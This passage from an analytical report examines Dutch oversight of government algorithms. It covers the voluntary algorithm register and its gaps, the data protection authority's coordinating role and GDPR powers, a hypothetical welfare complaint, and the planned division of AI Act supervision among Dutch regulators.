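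Some agencies have made more progress. According to the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, the benefits agency SVB has published all the category A and B algorithms it knows of, including two for risk selection. But an agency may not know of all its algorithms, especially if it buys its software. Gemeente.nu reported in *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (October 2026) that entries were incomplete and that bought-in algorithms were a blind spot.

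In September 2025 State Secretary Van Marum decided against a statutory duty for now. Instead, the ministry would develop its Algoritmekader, a guide to the responsible use of algorithms, into a standard that independent IT auditors could apply. The leaders of a public body would then have to answer for the audit result to their elected council or other governing body. Andries Kok of VNG, the association of municipalities, had also opposed a duty in 2024. He argued that lawmakers should first be clear about its purpose and whether municipalities could comply, although he considered a duty inevitable for high-risk algorithms.

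A duty to fill in a form does not make the answers accurate, and an audit could improve them. But an auditor who works from an organisation's own list may miss the same algorithms it missed. Audits and a duty would address different faults, so the plan for one is a weak reason to postpone the other.

The AI Act makes registration compulsory for high-risk AI systems, but in a European database, not the Dutch register. When the MPs asked whether algorithms would have to go into the Dutch register as soon as the Act took effect, Van Huffelen answered yes and then described the European database. According to a text republished by Privacy-Web, providers must register their systems there, and in some cases users must too. Under Article 49, those users include public authorities.

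The Dutch register has a wider scope than the European database because it also covers impactful algorithms that are not AI. DUO's risk profile, for example, would probably never appear in the European database. Article 49 puts high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and border control in a section of that database closed to the public. If the probation service's OxRec tool is high-risk AI, a suspect could probably read about it only in the Dutch register, and only if the service chose to publish it there.

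### Who uses the register

For the user study, ICTU held 43 interviews in May and June 2023 and watched people click through the website. ICTU concluded in its summary that most respondents found the register clear, easy and reliable, but the counts at the back of the report are less favourable. Twenty-seven people were happy with the initiative, but 28 did not find the register very useful yet, 28 had trouble reading the descriptions and 18 worried about empty fields. A search for "parkeren" (parking) returned nothing, although a search for "parkeer" returned results.

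Only four of the interviews were with citizens. The others were mainly with regulators, researchers, companies, campaign groups and public bodies, so the study is weak evidence of what the public wants. It is stronger evidence of the register's faults, because these people knew what to look for and still struggled. At the time of the interviews, the register had little more than a hundred entries, and the ministry has since changed the website.

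Around 400 people a week visited the register in mid-2023, which is few for a national website, and the senators doubted whether citizens would find it at all. But public scrutiny does not require many readers, because a single journalist who finds a suspicious input can inform everyone else. Kok also expected entries to prompt debate in municipal councils. The empty fields are a bigger problem for this scrutiny than the low number of visitors.

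Supporters also argue that registration makes organisations take stock of their algorithms. Some interviewees had seen it raise awareness within public bodies, and the government later used the register to map risk-selection tools. But registration does not guarantee a good overview. Amsterdam had the most entries of any municipality in February 2024, yet its local audit office had just found that the city lacked a good overview of the algorithms it used and had properly examined only one for fairness.

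Van Huffelen defended the early launch by saying that waiting for a perfect register would have taken too long and that organisations needed time to describe their algorithms carefully. This is a fair answer to complaints about the slow start, but a weaker one to seven interviewees' concern that a public body can expect questions and trouble if it publishes a sensitive algorithm. Under a voluntary system, the bodies with the most controversial algorithms have the most reason to leave them out. Gemeente.nu reported in 2024 that high-risk algorithms for detecting fraud were among those missing, though SVB's two later entries show that some agencies will publish risk-selection tools without a legal duty.

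## The data protection authority as algorithm supervisor

In December 2021, after the childcare benefits scandal, the new coalition government promised a supervisor to make sure algorithms were checked for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness. It gave the job to the data protection authority, the AP, which started this work in January 2023. There is no known text by Engelfriet on the AP in this role.

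### What the AP gained in 2023

The interior ministry described the AP's role as algorithm supervisor in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2022). The AP was to identify risks that cut across sectors, help supervisors work together, and encourage them to explain the rules jointly. The AP set up a coordinating unit for this, the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes. The planned budget was €1 million in 2023, €2 million in 2024, €3 million in 2025 and €3.6 million a year from 2026.

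The unit received no new power to inspect or punish. Other bodies, such as the financial markets authority and the health inspectorate, already dealt with algorithms in their own fields. In *Inrichting algoritmetoezicht*, an advisory report for the ministry, Nas and Ouburg (2022) counted at least 22 such supervisors. If the unit notices a problem, it can alert the responsible supervisor, which then decides whether to investigate.

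The experts the ministry consulted preferred this arrangement because judging an algorithm requires knowledge of the field where it is used. A 2019 study for the ministry had also found no gaps in supervisors' legal powers over government algorithms. Even in the scandal, the AP had the power to act against the tax authority, but it established the discrimination only in 2020, when the childcare model was no longer in use. If the problem was that the AP noticed too late, a unit that looks for risks is a reasonable remedy.

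The unit is small, however. Nas and Ouburg calculated that €1 million would pay for about 6.5 full-time staff, and they expected no visible improvement in supervision in the first year. At the same rate, €3.6 million would pay for about 23. Computable reported that critics called the budget a drop in the ocean, and in a Tweede Kamer debate an MP asked what a supervisor adds if it coordinates but doesn't inspect. In December 2023 the government told the Tweede Kamer that the unit would keep the same three goals and that enforcement would still rely on supervisors' existing powers.

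### The older power to investigate and fine

The AP's enforcement powers come from the GDPR. It can demand information from an organisation that processes personal data, order it to change or stop the processing, and attach a penalty payment to the order. It can also impose fines, which Dutch law extends to public bodies. The maximum is €20 million for breaking the GDPR's basic principles and €10 million for lapses such as a missing data protection impact assessment. From 2023 the AP received another €2.61 million a year to supervise algorithms that use personal data, separate from the coordinating unit's budget.

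The difference between the two roles matters when an algorithm uses no personal data. In a hypothetical example, a city ranks its neighbourhoods for housing inspections by building age and number of past violations. The ranking could repeatedly send inspectors to poor neighbourhoods, but the AP cannot use the GDPR to make the city withdraw it. The coordinating unit can describe the risk in a report, raise it with another supervisor or publish guidance. The GDPR applies once an inspector uses the ranking to open a file on a particular household, and the AP could then examine how the city treats the people in those files.

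### One complaint about a municipal risk profile

Suppose a woman on welfare has had to prove her entitlement three times in three years and suspects that a computer keeps selecting her. She would normally start with the municipality. She can object to a decision that cuts her benefit, but usually not to being chosen for a check. However, she can ask which personal data the municipality holds about her and how it uses them.

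A favourable audit may not settle whether an algorithm is biased. In 2021 the government told the Tweede Kamer that Rotterdam's internal auditors thought the makers of the city's welfare algorithm had considered bias carefully. According to the auditors, the input contained no protected characteristics such as nationality, and the city screened the output to prevent unnecessary checks. Yet the algorithm singled out people with a limited command of Dutch, and the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom (2023) listed it among the country's algorithm scandals in a letter to the AP.

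If she isn't satisfied, she can complain to the AP as the GDPR supervisor. Nas and Ouburg planned for the coordinating unit to refer complaints elsewhere, so it would not handle hers. The ministry had considered a special desk for complaints about algorithms, but the experts feared that another desk would confuse citizens and doubted it was worth the cost. Nas and Ouburg thought a desk would make it easier for people to get justice. Without one, she has to work out for herself that an unexplained welfare check may be a data protection matter.

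The AP must deal with her complaint, but the GDPR lets it decide how deeply to investigate. In 2025 it received more than 13,500 complaints and tips, 75% more than the year before (Monterie, 2026, *Klachtenregen bij Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*). Her complaint is more likely to stand out if it concerns a model that affects thousands of people rather than only her own file. If the AP does not deal with it, or tells her nothing about its progress for three months, she can go to court.

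An investigation could still stall for lack of evidence. The AP can demand the model's documentation and ask how often officials depart from its selections, but the city may not have the data on ethnic origin needed to test for indirect discrimination. Monterie (2026) reports in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* that the AP told the finance ministry that the tax authority may in exceptional cases use special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, to check for discrimination. The same reasoning could help a municipality, although what counts as "exceptional" is open to dispute.

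If the AP finds a violation, it can order the city to drop a characteristic or stop using the model, or it can fine the city. The order would help the woman more, because a fine doesn't by itself end the checks. Neither would restore a benefit she had already lost. To get it back, she needs the city to reconsider its decision or an administrative court to overturn it. The city can also challenge the AP's order in court, which may take years.

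### Reports, fines and calls for more enforcement

The Court of Audit gave an idea of the size of the task in *Algoritmes getoetst* (May 2022). It tested nine government algorithms against basic requirements, and six failed. Nine algorithms are too few to estimate the failure rate across government, and an algorithm can fail a requirement without harming anyone. But the government's own audit service reported a similar weakness that year. It found that developers often worked without clear criteria and that organisations often had no checks in place afterwards.

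With 23 staff, the AP's coordinating unit would be too small to test algorithms on any scale even if it had the power. The 1,450 algorithms registered by June 2026 would come to 63 per person, not counting unregistered ones.

The unit mainly publishes reports on risks. The first, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2023), called for compulsory, risk-based registration with a deadline. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI algoritmerisicos Nederland najaar 2023* (2023) welcomed a significant rise in registered algorithms but urged public bodies to move faster. It also proposed a national "delta plan" for algorithms and AI. The unit can put a subject on the agenda, but registration is still voluntary.

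The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) does not expect to do all the checking itself. In the version of *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI* (2025) published by the Eerste Kamer, it describes a cycle of democratic control in which elected representatives set the limits, public bodies are open about their systems, and audit offices, ombudsmen and journalists investigate independently. This is sensible for an authority with so few people, but it depends on public bodies disclosing their systems. The tax authority's childcare model shows how long a system can run unnoticed when they don't.

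Critics disagree about whether the AP is too strict or too timid. In their independent evaluation, *Evaluatie Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, Zouridis, Leenes and colleagues (2024) from Tilburg University and the consultancy Berenschot found that the AP had broadened its mission, interpreted the GDPR widely and promised a great deal. In a debate recorded by the Staten-Generaal, Dral, an MP for the liberal party VVD, drew on the evaluation to argue that the AP regularly takes untenable positions. Dral said these lead to years of litigation, which is expensive for the AP and for the organisations it fines.

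On government profiling, critics have more often found the AP too lenient. Its 2024 advice on selection tools drew criticism for giving agencies too much room. On 31 July 2026, the human rights organisations Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom wrote to the AP's new chair, Geert Potjewijd, asking for more enforcement. *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026) argued that the time for raising awareness had passed, and that organisations know their legal duties but refuse to change despite one scandal after another. One of its examples was the police, who had repeatedly admitted in legal proceedings that they processed data unlawfully but had neither deleted the records nor changed their methods.

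No public reply from Potjewijd is known. But in November 2026 the AP published findings on the tax authority that bear on the argument. The tax authority fell short on ten of the twelve points the AP checked, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). Some of the ten concerned security, such as tracking which employees look at which data. Two concerned issues central to the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority could not show that people played a meaningful part in decisions involving algorithms, and it did too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria.

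The AP said improvements were under way but slow, and pressed for more investment. The tax authority said it was unhappy with the conclusions and was looking for improvements it could speed up, but that getting data protection in order everywhere would take several more years.

These findings partly support the two organisations. The AP had already fined the tax authority several times, so the tax authority almost certainly knew its duties. But the fines had not been enough, and another one may not speed up repairs that take years. An order to stop using a particular selection criterion until the tax authority has tested it for discrimination seems more promising, because the tax authority could comply without first rebuilding everything else.

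### Dividing up the supervision of the AI Act

The AI Act will give the AP powers that apply even when no personal data is involved. EU countries have to appoint market surveillance authorities to enforce most of the Act, and the Dutch cabinet asked the AP's coordinating unit and the digital infrastructure inspectorate, RDI, how to divide the work. According to RDI's *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024), the supervisors prepared their advice together in workshops and other meetings, and two of their joint bodies approved it in October 2024. The cabinet adopted most of the advice. The supervisors' agreement is probably the coordinating unit's clearest achievement so far, because many of them were involved and they had interests of their own.

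Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026) presented the resulting plan to parliament in April 2026. It names ten authorities:

| Use of AI | Proposed authority |
|---|---|
| Public benefits and services, education, employment | AP |
| Law enforcement, migration and border control | AP |
| Critical infrastructure | RDI or the transport inspectorate ILT |
| Credit scoring and other financial services | Financial markets authority AFM and central bank DNB; AP outside the financial sector |
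| Courts | Procurator general at the Supreme Court; for the Council of State's judges, the president of their division |
| Products already under EU safety rules | The inspectorates that already supervise them, including those for consumer goods, labour and health care |

The AP would also supervise nearly all the banned practices, which would make it the main authority for government algorithms. It would supervise a machine-learning model that selects welfare recipients, and probably also the probation service's OxRec tool if that counts as high-risk AI. The AP could probably still use only the GDPR against a hand-written profile like DUO's.

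The cabinet wants AI Act supervision within the AP to be independent of GDPR supervision and equal to it. One board member would be responsible for AI Act supervision, and decisions would need that member's consent. This should keep the AP from neglecting the new work. But the woman with the welfare complaint might have a case under both laws, and two parts of the AP would then have to agree on how to handle it.

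Engelfriet's firm, ICTRecht, analysed the draft law in *One AI Act, Multiple Supervisory Authorities*. The article is unsigned, so its opinions cannot be attributed to him. The firm calls the AP the "linchpin" of the system and considers the division of supervision logical but not simple. It warns that overlapping supervisors could interpret the rules differently. That is a real concern for a company whose AI system is used in several sectors, but it matters less for government profiling, where most of the sensitive uses would go to the AP. Whether the supervisors will get enough staff and money is more important there, though the firm raises this only briefly.

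ICTRecht also describes new powers in the draft law, the most striking of which lets supervisors investigate under a false identity by posing as ordinary users of an AI system. This could work well with a public chatbot but would be of little use with a benefits model, which citizens never operate. The AP would learn more about such a model from its training data and the records of whom the agency selected.

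The supervisors don't have these powers yet. The public consultation on the bill ran until 1 June 2026, according to Digital Government's *Consultation on AI Act implementation bill now open* (2026). The cabinet then had to revise the text, get the Council of State's advice and find all the money for the plan before sending the bill to parliament, where both chambers must approve it. There is no known announcement that the bill had reached parliament by early December 2026.

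The cabinet accepted the delay to design the system carefully, and pointed out that the Act's obligations apply even without a Dutch law. But the delay means that no Dutch authority can yet use the Act's own powers against a public body that breaks the first bans, which have applied since February 2025. If the AI system processes personal data, the AP can use the GDPR in the meantime. The high-risk duties are less urgent because they start only in December 2027, and the AP has already advised organisations to prepare for the assessment they will need then (Monterie, 2026, *AP waarschuwt*).

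A lack of money could delay the law or weaken it once it is in force. The cabinet has said that supervisors may need extra funds for the AI Act, or may have to take them from existing work. Monterie (2026) reports in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* that the AP's total budget is due to fall by €3.1 million in 2027, to €56.8 million. The cut is almost as large as the coordinating unit's entire planned budget. Unless the cabinet adds money for the new tasks, the AP will have to prepare for the high-risk rules with fewer resources than it had in 2026, while complaints under existing rules are rising.
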